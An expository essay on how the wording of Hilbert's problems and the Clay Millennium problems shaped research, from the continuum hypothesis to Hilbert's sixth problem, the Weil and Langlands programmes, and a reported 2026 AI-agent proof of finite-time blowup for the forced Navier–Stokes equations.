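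Paul Cohen proved in 1963 that the axioms cannot prove the hypothesis either. He enlarged a universe of sets instead of shrinking it, adding so many new real numbers that at least one infinite size fell between the size of the set of whole numbers and that of the set of real numbers. Adding sets could easily have broken an axiom or made two different infinite sizes equal. Cohen prevented this with a method he called forcing. He specified the new numbers through finite pieces of information at a time, which let him work out what would be true in the larger universe before building it.

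The encyclopedia counts this as a solution, though an unexpected one, and Hilbert's lecture gives some support to that view. Hilbert included the attempt to prove Euclid's parallel axiom from the other axioms of geometry among the old problems that had been satisfactorily solved. The attempt failed because there are consistent geometries in which the parallel axiom is false. Mathematicians no longer ask which of these geometries is true, and one could treat the continuum hypothesis the same way.

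Gödel rejected the comparison. He thought the real numbers are a definite collection, that the hypothesis is either true or false of it, and that the axioms describe it incompletely. On this view, Cohen's proof shows that the axioms are insufficient, and the problem is to find better ones. Gödel hoped that axioms asserting the existence of extremely large infinite sets would help, but in 1967 Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay showed that the standard axioms of this kind also leave the hypothesis undecided.

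Other candidate axioms give conflicting answers. David Asperó and Ralf Schindler proved in 2021 that one powerful axiom implies another that set theorists had studied separately. Both make the continuum hypothesis false, with exactly one infinite size between that of the whole numbers and that of the real line. Hugh Woodin, who formulated the second axiom, later turned to a different approach that would make the hypothesis true. Joel David Hamkins argues that there are many equally legitimate universes of sets, and that mathematicians already have the answer because they know in great detail how the hypothesis behaves across them. The dispute is over whether the hypothesis is true or false independently of the axioms chosen. A further theorem could settle it only by making some new axiom convincing to nearly everyone.

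In the second problem, the axioms matter less than which methods of proof are allowed. Hilbert asked for a proof that the axioms of arithmetic can never lead to a contradiction. He had already dealt with the same question for geometry by describing points with coordinates, so that any contradiction in geometry would also appear in arithmetic. There was no simpler theory to which arithmetic could be reduced in the same way, and Hilbert wanted a "direct" proof. He expected to find one by modifying the known methods of reasoning about irrational numbers, but he did not say which modifications he would accept.

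Hilbert was also vague about which arithmetic he meant. His axioms describe the real numbers, including the continuity of the line. Later accounts, including the Simons Foundation's, usually discuss Peano arithmetic, a weaker system that covers only the whole numbers.

The consistency of Peano arithmetic takes two lines to prove if every ordinary method is allowed. The whole numbers satisfy its axioms, so everything that follows from the axioms is true of them, and a statement and its negation cannot both be true. This proof would not reassure anyone who doubted that infinite collections make sense. In the 1920s Hilbert therefore demanded "finitary" reasoning, which deals only with finite strings of symbols, but he never specified exactly which reasoning qualified.

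Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 made such a proof much less likely. It showed that no consistent, explicitly given system that contains enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Peano arithmetic appears able to express all the reasoning that Hilbert called finitary, and if it can, no finitary proof of its consistency exists. Gödel at first allowed that some finitary argument might fall outside the system.

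Gerhard Gentzen found a positive answer in 1936 by accepting one stronger principle about ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on up to ω + ω, and much later by ω², ω^ω and higher towers of powers. The first ordinal beyond all these towers is ε₀. A countdown through the ordinals can be as long as one likes, but it always ends. For instance, a countdown from ω + ω might go first to ω + 1,000, which leaves at most a thousand steps to ω. The step after ω must be to a whole number, and only finitely many steps remain from there.

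Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in Peano arithmetic. He then showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would make the ordinals decrease forever, so no proof of a contradiction exists. Every step is finitary except the assumption that a sequence of ordinals below ε₀ cannot decrease forever, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

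The encyclopedia therefore lists a negative solution by Gödel and positive ones by Gentzen and, in 1941, Pyotr Novikov, both using techniques that Hilbert "would not have allowed". That fairly describes Hilbert's position in the 1920s, but his 1900 lecture had not ruled out such techniques, so a reader who goes by the original wording could reasonably call Gentzen's proof a solution.

### Several readings

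Hilbert's thirteenth problem came from nomography, the art of solving equations with printed charts. A chart can easily show a quantity that depends on two others, and an engineer can read a result off one chart and carry it to the next. Hilbert wanted to know which quantities are out of reach of any finite chain of such charts. Earlier algebraists had simplified the general seventh-degree equation to

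f⁷ + xf³ + yf² + zf + 1 = 0

in which the root f depends on the three quantities x, y and z. Hilbert suspected that no chain of functions of two variables could produce this root, and he asked for a proof that the equation is not solvable with "any continuous functions of only two arguments".

A continuous function is one whose value makes no sudden jumps. Read this way, Hilbert's suspicion was wrong. Andrei Kolmogorov and his nineteen-year-old student Vladimir Arnold proved in 1956 and 1957 that chains of continuous functions of two variables can produce every continuous function of three or more. Kolmogorov then found that addition is the only function of two variables one needs. On any bounded region, each continuous function F of three variables has the form

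F(x, y, z) = Φ₁(α₁(x) + β₁(y) + γ₁(z)) + … + Φ₇(α₇(x) + β₇(y) + γ₇(z))

where every function on the right apart from addition has a single variable. A familiar special case is the product of three positive numbers, which one can find by adding their logarithms and converting the sum back. For most functions the ingredients are extremely irregular, and the encyclopedia warns that the result changes drastically if one requires them to be smooth.

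Hilbert seems to have had something else in mind. Directly after the request, he added that he had a rigorous proof that some analytic (very smooth) functions of three variables cannot be built from any finite chain of functions of two variables. Kolmogorov and Arnold's theorem would contradict this if the functions of two variables only had to be continuous, so Hilbert must have meant analytic ones. When he returned to the subject in a 1927 paper on equations of the ninth degree, he used algebraic functions, such as √(x + y), which solve a polynomial equation whose coefficients depend on the variables. The Simons Foundation reports that passages in Arnold's work have recently led mathematicians to re-examine what Hilbert wanted.

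Richard Brauer gave the algebraic version of Hilbert's 13th problem a precise form in 1975. Benson Farb and Jesse Wolfson revived the idea in *Resolvent degree, Hilbert's 13th Problem and geometry* (2018), which describes Brauer's paper as "never-cited". The resolvent degree of a family of equations is the smallest d for which some formula gives the roots using only algebraic functions of at most d variables, with ordinary arithmetic allowed freely. The quadratic equation x² + bx + c = 0 has resolvent degree 1, because arithmetic combines b and c into the single quantity b² − 4c, and the formula then takes its square root.

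The resolvent degree is also 1 for the fifth-degree equation, even though no formula built from square roots, cube roots and the like solves it in general. One can reduce the equation to t⁵ + t + a = 0, whose solution is an algebraic function of the single quantity a. Hilbert's simplified seventh-degree equation contains three quantities, so its resolvent degree is at most 3. In these terms, his suspicion was that it is exactly 3. He made similar guesses of 2 for the sixth degree and 4 for the eighth.

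Edens and Reichstein (2024) explain in *Hilbert's 13th problem in prime characteristic* that mathematicians had not yet proved, for any degree of equation, that the resolvent degree is greater than 1. They also showed that all three of Hilbert's guesses can fail in number systems where adding 1 to itself a certain prime number of times gives 0. In *Hilbert's 13th Problem for Algebraic Groups*, Reichstein (2022) had extended the definition of resolvent degree to a wide range of symmetry groups and proved that the resolvent degree is at most 5 for the connected ones. No example above 1 was known for these groups either.

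The twenty-first problem concerns how the solutions of a linear differential equation change when one follows them around a singular point, where the equation's coefficients become infinite. The function √z behaves similarly around 0. If it starts with the value 1 at z = 1 and changes continuously as z moves once around 0 in the complex plane, its value is −1 when z returns to 1. After a circuit around a singular point, each solution of the differential equation comes back as a fixed combination of the original solutions. Mathematicians call the record of all these combinations the monodromy. Hilbert asked for a proof that, for any choice of singular points and monodromy, there is an equation that has them.

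Hilbert asked for an equation "of the Fuchsian class", but then required only that the solutions become infinite "of only finite order" at the singular points, which is a different condition. A singular point is Fuchsian if the coefficients grow no faster than 1/z near it, where z is the distance from the point. It is regular if the solutions grow no faster than some power of 1/z. Lazarus Fuchs proved in 1868 that the two conditions are equivalent for a single equation with one unknown function. For a system of linked equations, every Fuchsian point is regular, but a regular point need not be Fuchsian.

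Bothner (2020), in *On the origins of Riemann-Hilbert problems in mathematics*, gives a small example that amounts to the system

u′ = v,  v′ = −3u/(16z²)

Its solutions have u = z^(1/4) and u = z^(3/4), with v = u′ in each case. None of these grows faster than a power of 1/z near 0, so the point is regular. But the point isn't Fuchsian, because one coefficient has z² in its denominator.

In this case the defect is easy to repair. Replacing v with w = zv turns the system into

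u′ = w/z,  w′ = (w − 3u/16)/z

which is Fuchsian. The monodromy is the same, because the factor z returns to its old value after a circuit. But that factor is zero at 0 and infinite at infinity, and every rational factor that vanishes somewhere becomes infinite somewhere else, with infinity counting as a point. A repair at one singular point can therefore do damage at another.

Bothner distinguishes three readings of Hilbert's request.

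| What one has to find | Always possible? | Settled by |
|---|---|---|
| A single Fuchsian equation with no extra singular points | No | Henri Poincaré, 1884 |
| A system whose singular points are all regular | Yes | Josip Plemelj, 1908 |
| A system whose singular points are all Fuchsian | No | Andrei Bolibrukh, 1989 |

Poincaré argued by counting constants. A single Fuchsian equation with two independent solutions and four singular points has eight adjustable constants, but the monodromy has nine. A Fuchsian system of two linked equations also has nine. Hilbert wrote that counting the constants made a positive answer probable, which suggests that he had systems in mind, or at least equations with extra singular points. Bothner also thinks Hilbert probably meant Fuchsian systems.

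Plemelj knew the difference between regular and Fuchsian singular points. His 1908 paper correctly constructs a system with the required monodromy and only regular singular points, then correctly makes all of them Fuchsian except possibly one. His argument for the last point has a gap that nobody noticed for more than seventy years. Mathematicians considered the problem solved and turned to constructing such systems explicitly. In 1979 Wil Dekkers proved that a Fuchsian system always exists when there are two linked equations, but he did not present the result as progress on Hilbert's problem because Plemelj was thought to have solved it.

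Armando Treibich Kohn and, separately, Arnold and Yulij Ilyashenko pointed out the gap in the early 1980s. Kohn showed that Plemelj's conclusion still holds if at least one of the matrices describing the monodromy is diagonalisable, as most matrices are. Plemelj had died in 1967, probably without learning of the mistake.

Bolibrukh's 1989 counterexample is a system of three linked equations with singular points at −1, 0, ½ and 1. All four are regular, and all but the one at 0 are Fuchsian. Bolibrukh proved that no Fuchsian system has the same singular points and monodromy, though moving the points slightly can make one possible again. In 1992 Bolibrukh and Vladimir Kostov independently proved that a Fuchsian system always exists if the monodromy is irreducible, meaning that no smaller family of solutions is carried into itself by every circuit.

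### Was the ambiguity productive?

Jeremy Gray defends Hilbert by arguing that the vague entries were vague for a purpose. That defence would be strongest if settling a problem's meaning had regularly mattered more than answering it. This was clearly true of the tenth problem, since the definition of a procedure became the foundation of computer science, while the answer ruled out something few number theorists were looking for. But the tenth problem deserves only part of the credit for that definition, because Church and Turing were working on a different question. Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had published that question in 1928, calling for a procedure to decide whether any given statement of logic is valid, again without defining "procedure".

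The second problem supports the claim fairly well. Few mathematicians seriously feared that whole-number arithmetic was contradictory, and a proof that relies on ε₀ would do little to reassure anyone who did. But to work on the question, Hilbert and his successors had to treat proofs as mathematical objects, and Gentzen's ordinals gave logicians a way to compare the strength of systems. They did this without ever agreeing on exactly what "finitary" means.

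Zermelo's axioms for set theory are a better example of productive ambiguity than the continuum hypothesis. Hilbert had left open whether a well-ordering of the real numbers had to be given explicitly or only proved to exist, and the dispute over Zermelo's answer helped produce the axioms. Hilbert stated the continuum hypothesis exactly. Its main benefits were the methods that Gödel and Cohen developed because the problem was hard, and set theorists have since applied them to many other questions.

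The ambiguity in the thirteenth problem seems to have held back work on its algebraic version. Kolmogorov and Arnold might not have looked for their remarkable theorem if Hilbert had written "algebraic" instead of "continuous", but once they proved it, the problem appeared to be solved. Brauer's definition came eighteen years later and then attracted no citations for four decades. The neglect may have had other causes, but people are less likely to look for open questions in a problem with a celebrated solution. So far the definition has mainly shown how little anyone knows about the algebraic version.

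The looser reading of the twenty-first problem proved more valuable than the strict one. *The Birkhoff-Grothendieck theorem* (Wone, 2023) traces a line of work from the looser reading through Helmut Röhrl to Pierre Deligne, who extended the correspondence between differential equations and monodromy to higher dimensions. Bolibrukh's answer to the strict reading concerns a narrow set of exceptions. But if Hilbert had stated the two conditions separately, mathematicians could still have developed the broader theory, and they would have been less likely to neglect the strict version for seventy years. Clearer wording would have shown readers that the step from regular to Fuchsian points in Plemelj's proof was the one to check, though it would not have repaired the proof.

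## Research programmes listed as problems

Hilbert's twenty-third problem, on the calculus of variations, is a research programme with no definite endpoint. Clearer wording could not have given it one, and Hilbert knew this. He introduced it by saying that he had so far kept to problems "as definite and special as possible", because these attract mathematicians most and influence science longest, but that he would close with a general one. His fourth, sixth and sixteenth problems are also programmes, although he did not label them that way.

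### The twenty-third problem

The calculus of variations looks for the curve or surface that makes some quantity, such as length or travel time, as small as possible. Hilbert thought mathematicians undervalued it, perhaps partly because they lacked modern textbooks. Grattan-Guinness asks why Hilbert singled out this branch, and answers that his interest in a related question, the twentieth problem, had recently drawn him to it.

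Hilbert also gave his readers a new method. Suppose one wants the curve y(x) between two fixed points that minimises

J = ∫ F(x, y, y′) dx

where y′ is the slope of the curve. A standard equation supplies candidates, but proving that a candidate beats every other curve took long calculations. Hilbert covered the region with a family of candidates, wrote p(x, y) for the slope of the candidate through each point, and formed a second integral:

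J* = ∫ [F(x, y, p) + (y′ − p) F_p(x, y, p)] dx

Here F_p is the rate at which F changes with the slope. For a suitable family, J* has the same value on every curve between the two points, and on the candidate, where y′ = p, it equals J. The value of J on another curve therefore exceeds its value on the candidate by J − J*, calculated along that other curve alone. For length, F = √(1 + y′²) and the candidates are parallel straight lines. At each point, the difference between the integrands of J and J* is the height of the graph of √(1 + s²) above one of its tangents. This is never negative, so no curve is shorter than the straight line.

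The Simons Foundation reports that Hilbert and others made rapid progress in the subject over the next few decades. The method probably contributed more to this progress than the listing did, since Hilbert could have published the method anywhere.

### Axioms for probability

In the sixth problem, Hilbert asked mathematicians to treat physics as he had just treated geometry, by deriving each branch from explicit axioms. Grattan-Guinness points out that Hilbert passed over electromagnetism, then a major research area, and did not elaborate on the problem in the lecture. The longer printed text contains two more specific requests, one about probability and one about the motion of fluids.

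For the axioms of probability, Hilbert referred readers to Georg Bohlmann's work on insurance mathematics. He did not explain what would make one set of axioms better than another, and several competed. In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed axioms based on long-run frequencies in infinite sequences of trials. Most mathematicians eventually preferred the system that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. Kolmogorov started with the set of all possible outcomes and assigned a probability P to certain collections of outcomes, which he called events, under three rules:

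- P(A) is never negative.
- The event containing every outcome has probability 1.
- If no two of the events A₁, A₂, A₃, … can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …, even if the list is infinite.

For example, the first head in a series of fair coin tosses comes on toss 1, 2, 3, … with probability ½, ¼, ⅛, …. These probabilities add up to 1, so a head will eventually appear with probability 1.

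Kolmogorov's axioms treat probability like area, which let him use the theory of measure that Henri Lebesgue had developed just after Hilbert's lecture. Mathematicians adopted the axioms because they could build the rest of probability theory on them, including random processes in continuous time.

### From colliding balls to fluids

Physicists can describe a gas as molecules obeying Newton's laws, or as a continuous fluid with a density, velocity and temperature at each point. Hilbert wanted mathematicians to develop the limiting processes that lead "from the atomistic view to the laws of motion of continua". Deng, Hani and Ma did this for one kind of gas in *Hilbert's sixth problem* (2025).

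Their gas consists of N hard balls of diameter ε that bounce off one another without losing energy. The balls move in a box whose opposite sides are joined, so that a ball leaving on the right re-enters on the left. The derivation goes through an equation that Ludwig Boltzmann introduced in 1872, which tracks only how the balls are distributed over positions and velocities. In three dimensions it has two steps:

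1. Increase the number of balls and shrink them, keeping α = Nε² fixed. A moving ball sweeps out a tube whose cross-section is proportional to ε², so α measures how often it collides. In this limit the distribution follows Boltzmann's equation.
2. Let α grow without bound. Depending on the starting conditions, Boltzmann's equation then yields the compressible Euler equations or the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations, both standard descriptions of fluids.

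Harold Grad identified the condition on α about half a century after Hilbert's lecture. According to *On particles and waves* (Kenig, 2026), mathematicians could not state the step from Newton's laws to Boltzmann's equation as a clear question until then. The condition also restricts the result to thin gases. If the diameter of the balls is halved, keeping α fixed requires four times as many of them. Each has an eighth of the volume, so together they fill half as much of the box, and the fraction they fill approaches zero as the diameter shrinks.

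Boltzmann had assumed that two balls about to collide are statistically independent. They may not be if they have collided before, or if both have hit a third ball. In 1975 Oscar Lanford derived the equation for very short times, before such repeat collisions could build up. Those times were too short for the second step, because a larger α means more collisions in any fixed period.

Deng and colleagues first solved the long-time problem in unbounded space, where the balls eventually fly apart and the number of collisions among a given number of balls has a maximum. In the box, the number of collisions has no maximum. However, two balls can collide twice in a row only if at least one of them wraps around the box, so their relative velocity must lie very close to one of a limited number of directions. The chance of this shrinks like ε². To control longer patterns of collisions, Deng and colleagues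 cut them into small pieces and bound the probability of each.

The theorems assume that the limiting equations have a smooth solution for the whole period. Whether the Navier–Stokes equations always have one is the subject of a Clay problem. The theorems also require that α grow only extremely slowly, if at all, as the balls shrink, because α times the elapsed time must stay well below √(log|log ε|). For balls the size of an air molecule in a box one metre wide, that expression is about 1.8, while α for ordinary air is around four million. The theorems therefore describe a mathematical limit and do not estimate the error for a real box of air.

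*Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) objects that a full solution would cover gases and fluids of every density and would derive the fluid equations without using Boltzmann's equation as an intermediate step. The density objection is right about coverage, since Hilbert wrote about continua in general, which include liquids and elastic solids. But Deng and colleagues claim only to derive the equations through Boltzmann's theory. It is less clear whether Hilbert had that route in mind. His footnote cites Boltzmann's lectures on mechanics rather than those on gases, but he later took that route himself, showing how Boltzmann's equation leads approximately to the fluid equations. Kenig reports that work on deriving the fluid equations directly has so far needed extra assumptions, such as artificial random forces.

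Deng received a Fields Medal in July 2026, partly for this work. The citation, reproduced in the Simons Foundation's *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to 4 of World’s Top Mathematicians* (2026), limits the achievement to "rarefied gases".

### The fourth and sixteenth problems

In his fourth problem, Hilbert called for the construction and "systematic treatment" of geometries in which a straight line is the shortest path. Later mathematicians narrowed the problem. The version in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics is to find every way of measuring distance that makes ordinary straight lines the shortest paths.

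Herbert Busemann constructed such distances in the plane by giving every collection of lines a weight and defining the distance from A to C as the total weight of the lines that cross the segment AC. A line that crosses one side of a triangle must also cross another, so every line that crosses AC also crosses AB or BC, and a detour through B is never shorter. In 1973 Aleksei Pogorelov proved that every continuous distance of the required kind in the plane arises this way if it is the same in both directions. This answers the narrowed question, but Hilbert's wider request remains unanswered, which helps explain why authorities disagree about whether anyone has solved the fourth problem.

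The sixteenth problem begins with algebraic curves, which are the solutions of a polynomial equation in two variables. A curve of degree n has at most (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 + 1 separate branches, or eleven for degree 6. Hilbert asked how these branches can be arranged relative to one another. He had convinced himself, "by a complicated process", that when a curve of degree 6 has eleven branches, one must surround either exactly one or exactly nine of the others. This claim was definite enough to be disproved, and Dmitrii Gudkov later did so by finding an arrangement with five branches inside and five outside. Gudkov also completed the list of possible arrangements for degree 6.

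Hilbert also mentioned that nobody knew how many separate sheets a surface of degree 4 can have. Viatcheslav Kharlamov showed in 1972 that the maximum is ten. Another part of the problem concerns limit cycles, closed paths that nearby solutions of a differential equation spiral towards or away from. Mathematicians can work through the problem one degree at a time, but in June 2026 the Simons Foundation described the question about curves as unresolved even for degree 8.

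### Definite problems or programmes?

Hilbert believed that searching for methods without a definite problem in mind is mostly futile. He quoted Johann Bernoulli, who had published a challenge so that other mathematicians could test their methods on it. If a method cannot solve a definite problem, everyone can see that it has failed, but almost any result in the field counts as progress on Hilbert's 23rd problem, the further development of the calculus of variations.

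Vladimir Arnold, who helped to solve Hilbert's thirteenth problem, preferred broad programmes of exploration to yes-or-no questions. He thought a formulation fixed in advance would restrict what mathematicians looked for. In the prefaces to his own collected problems, he repeated Henri Poincaré's opinion that only problems of little interest can be put as yes-or-no questions, and gave Fermat's Last Theorem as an example.

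In practice, Arnold posed both broad programmes and definite questions. Of the 772 problems he collected, one is "Complexify the homology theory" and another is whether a quantity called the corank is a topological invariant. Some of the most influential are definite conjectures from the 1960s about the minimum number of fixed points of certain transformations from mechanics. The field of symplectic topology grew out of these conjectures.

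In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston objects to measuring progress by theorems at all. He thinks mathematicians produce human understanding, and that giving credit mainly for theorems slows them down. His evidence comes from two fields he worked in. One was the study of foliations, which divide a space into layers, where he quickly proved several major theorems as a young man. Within a couple of years mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field, although he believed many approachable questions remained. His papers were hard to learn from, and newcomers saw little credit left to win.

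After Thurston conjectured that every three-dimensional space can be cut into pieces with standard geometries, he sent notes to about 1,200 people and concentrated on explaining his way of thinking. He was slow to publish proofs, which left theorems for others to prove, and the field thrived.

This is one man's recollection of two fields that may have differed in other ways. It is good evidence that people need concepts they can learn, but weak evidence against definite goals, because Thurston's own geometrization conjecture is definite. Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002–2003. As Thurston had expected, the proof did not extend Thurston's argument for a special case.

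### The Weil conjectures

The strongest cases for programmes are connected sets of conjectures. In 1949 André Weil published one such set, about counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Take

y² = x³ + x + 1

and keep only the remainders of numbers after division by 5. There are eight solutions, and mathematicians add one "at infinity" to make nine. The five remainders belong to larger number systems with 25, 125 and in general 5ᵐ elements, in which the number of solutions is

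Nₘ = 5ᵐ + 1 − (aᵐ + bᵐ), where a + b = −3 and ab = 5

This gives 9, 27 and 108 for the first three systems. The complex numbers a and b both have absolute value √5, so Nₘ never differs from 5ᵐ + 1 by more than 2 × √(5ᵐ). There are two such numbers because the ordinary complex solutions of the equation form the surface of a doughnut, which has two independent loops.

Weil had proved the corresponding facts for all curves. He conjectured that in higher dimensions, too, a finite set of numbers determines every count, that the sizes of these numbers follow a fixed pattern (a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis), and that the shape of the complex solutions determines how many of these numbers there are.

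Weil also saw that a proof might come from a theory of cohomology, a way of counting holes, that worked over finite number systems. In 1958 Alexander Grothendieck told the International Congress of Mathematicians that finding this theory had been the initial aim of his work on the subject, which is unusually direct evidence that Weil's conjectures steered research. Bernard Dwork proved part of the conjectures in 1960 by other means, and Grothendieck and his collaborators built the theory during the 1960s. In 1973 Pierre Deligne proved the statement about sizes without the further conjectures that Grothendieck had hoped to use. If Weil had prescribed a method as well as a result, he might have excluded both Dwork's proof and Deligne's.

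### The Langlands programme

In 1967 Robert Langlands sent Weil a handwritten letter of seventeen pages proposing links between number theory and highly symmetric functions. Some of them extend Hilbert's ninth problem to the non-abelian cases that Artin's reciprocity law leaves out. The equation y² + y = x³ − x² shows the kind of link Langlands had in mind. Multiply out the infinite product

q (1 − q)² (1 − q¹¹)² (1 − q²)² (1 − q²²)² (1 − q³)² (1 − q³³)² …

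to get q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + 2q⁶ − 2q⁷ − …. For any prime p other than 11, the number of solutions among the remainders after division by p is p minus the coefficient of qᵖ. For 2, 3, 5 and 7 this gives 4, 4, 4 and 9 solutions, which anyone can confirm by hand.

Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura had already suggested that every equation of this type has a matching series, and their conjecture became part of the larger programme. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from it. Andrew Wiles then worked on the conjecture and by 1994, with help from Richard Taylor, had proved enough of it to establish Fermat's Last Theorem. His proof started from a theorem of Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell.

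Fermat's Last Theorem, Arnold's example of a problem of little value, led Wiles to a central part of the programme, as Hilbert would have expected. But the programme supplied the method, and Fermat's equation alone had given mathematicians no reason to look for one there.

Neither Weil nor Langlands offered a prize. Their programmes are among the most successful in modern mathematics, and historians seldom write about programmes that failed, so these two cases cannot show how often a set of conjectures guides research well.

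### What a vague entry needs

An entry with no defined endpoint can steer research if it contains at least one sub-problem that someone could solve. Hilbert's sentence about atoms and continua set a goal, but mathematicians had no precise first problem to work on until Grad supplied one. Weil and Langlands gave their readers much more to start with. They stated general conjectures, pointed to special cases already proved, and made predictions that others could test by calculation, so a false conjecture would probably have failed in some small example long before anyone had devoted a career to it.

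Several sub-problems of increasing difficulty are better than a single problem. Researchers can work through Hilbert's sixteenth problem degree by degree, and each finished case is a result in its own right. Newcomers also need the background explained, as Thurston learned from his work on foliations. Hilbert did some of this for the twenty-third problem by demonstrating a method, but he left readers to find their own questions.

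The name of a whole programme can also come to mean just one definite sub-problem. Kenig notes that mathematicians now often use "Hilbert's sixth problem" for the question about atoms and continua alone. A reader who hears that Deng and colleagues resolved Hilbert's sixth problem could easily conclude that they axiomatized physics. An author can reduce this risk by stating next to each sub-problem which part of the programme it covers.

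## When the wording and the intention differ: Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills

The Clay Institute published official descriptions of its seven problems that are far more exact than most entries on Hilbert's list. But the written question was not always the one specialists had in mind. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, by proving an alternative that few specialists had worked on. In October it announced a proof of one half of the Yang–Mills problem, but the problem as written requires both.

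### The Navier–Stokes equations

The equations describe a fluid that nobody can compress, such as water:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each point and moment, and p is the pressure. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid of density 1, with acceleration on the left and forces on the right.

- ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point.
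- (u · ∇)u is the acceleration of a parcel as it moves to a place where the velocity is different. The current under a bridge may be perfectly steady, but a leaf still speeds up as it drifts into a narrower stretch of the river.
- νΔu is the friction between neighbouring parcels, which evens out differences in velocity. The positive number ν is the viscosity, which is larger for honey than for water.
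- −∇p pushes fluid from high pressure towards low pressure.
- f is a force from outside, such as gravity or a propeller.

The second equation says that as much fluid enters any small region as leaves it.

The term (u · ∇)u causes the difficulty because it lets fast motion produce still faster motion. Viscosity counteracts this. The open question was whether viscosity always prevents a smooth flow from reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Mathematicians call such a breakdown a singularity or a blowup.

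### Four alternatives

Charles Fefferman, a mathematician at Princeton, wrote the official description. He asked for a proof of any one of four statements, "to give reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem":

- A: In infinite space with f = 0, every permitted starting velocity leads to a smooth solution that lasts forever.
- B: The same holds, again with f = 0, for flows that repeat periodically in all three directions.
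- C: In infinite space, there are a permitted starting velocity and a permitted force for which no smooth solution lasts forever.
- D: The same holds for periodic flows.

The starting velocity must be smooth, meaning that it can be differentiated any number of times, and it must satisfy the second equation. In infinite space, it must also die away very rapidly at large distances. The force must be smooth too, and must die away over time and, in infinite space, with distance. A solution in infinite space counts only if its kinetic energy stays below a fixed bound.

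A is the statement that unforced fluids always stay smooth, and C is the statement that fluids sometimes break down under a smooth force. Zero counts as a smooth force, so if A is false, C is true. But a proof of C does not refute A, because the breakdown may depend on the force. At least one of the two statements must be true, and as far as anyone knew in 2000 both could be. B and D are related in the same way. Every term in Fefferman's description has a fixed meaning, and everyone could tell what would count as a solution, yet one mathematician could have met the conditions by proving A and another by proving C.

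### Building a singularity in layers

Most specialists left the force out because they wanted to know whether a fluid can break down through its own motion. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Fefferman gave a similar reason for leaving out walls: without a boundary, "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff".

A force can also make the question trivial, because one can write down any flow and define f as the amount by which it fails to satisfy the unforced equation. For example, the function u = 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite at t = 1. It satisfies u′ = −u + f only if f = 1/(1 − t)² + 1/(1 − t), so the force becomes infinite as well and the blowup is no surprise. But the same u satisfies u′ = u² + f with f = 0, because u′ and u² both equal 1/(1 − t)² and cancel. A forced singularity is interesting only if the terms of the equation cancel well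 enough to leave a smooth force.

The usual approach to finding a blowup used no external force. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid without viscosity in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions, and found what looked like a blowup. Many specialists then looked for singularities by computer and tried to turn the simulations into proofs by bounding every error. Diego Córdoba in Madrid and his doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa instead worked without computers and allowed an external force.

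They built a flow in layers. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the idea for an abstract equation N(u) = f, where N(u) stands for everything except the force. Start with a broad flow u₁ that satisfies the equation with a force f₁. Shortly before the intended breakdown, add a much finer ripple u₂, so that

N(u₁ + u₂) = f₁ + f₂

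The ripple should be strong and the extra force f₂ weak, which is possible because the broad flow amplifies the ripple exponentially. The ripple hardly affects the broad flow in return, as Tao (2026) noted on Mastodon. It then takes over just in time to amplify the next, finer ripple. Repeating this over infinitely many layers produces the singularity.

Each layer needs only a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. A ripple of height a and frequency λ has slopes of about aλ, and each further derivative multiplies this by about λ. Suppose the nth force has frequency 2ⁿ and height 4⁻ⁿ. Its slopes are about 2⁻ⁿ, so they have a finite sum, but its second derivatives are about 1 for every n, so their sum need not be finite. If the heights are 2^(−n²) instead, the derivatives of every order have finite sums. Fefferman's conditions require this much faster decrease,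 which Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not achieved for the fluid equations closest to the prize problem.

On 7 September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, with extensive help from AI models, announced singularities with smooth forces for three systems simpler than Navier–Stokes. One was the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. The remaining step was to restore viscosity, which damps a ripple of spatial frequency λ at a rate proportional to λ² and so damps most strongly the very fine layers that the method needs.

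### OpenAI's proof

OpenAI announced a proof of C and D about twelve hours later. As late as June, Howlett had seen "a more human path forward" in the latest results on fluids (*The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*, 2026).

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company gave A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others, so the four-way wording directly shaped what the agents looked for. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and produced a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to write and check a version in Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, more than the prize, which OpenAI does not intend to claim.

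The theorem in OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* starts with a fluid at rest. A smooth force acts on it within a bounded region, and at time t = 1 the speed becomes infinite while the total kinetic energy stays bounded. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, flows out along its axis, and becomes ever thinner and relatively longer. If τ = 1 − t is the time left, then up to constant factors

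radius = τ^(1/2), height = τ^(1/2 − h), speed = τ^(−1/2 − h)

where h is a fixed positive number below 1/100. The volume of the core is about radius² × height = τ^(3/2 − h). Its kinetic energy is about speed² × volume = τ^(1/2 − 3h), which goes to zero. Each time the remaining time falls to a hundredth, the speed grows slightly more than tenfold and the energy of the core falls to little more than a tenth. Conservation of energy therefore does nothing to prevent this singularity.

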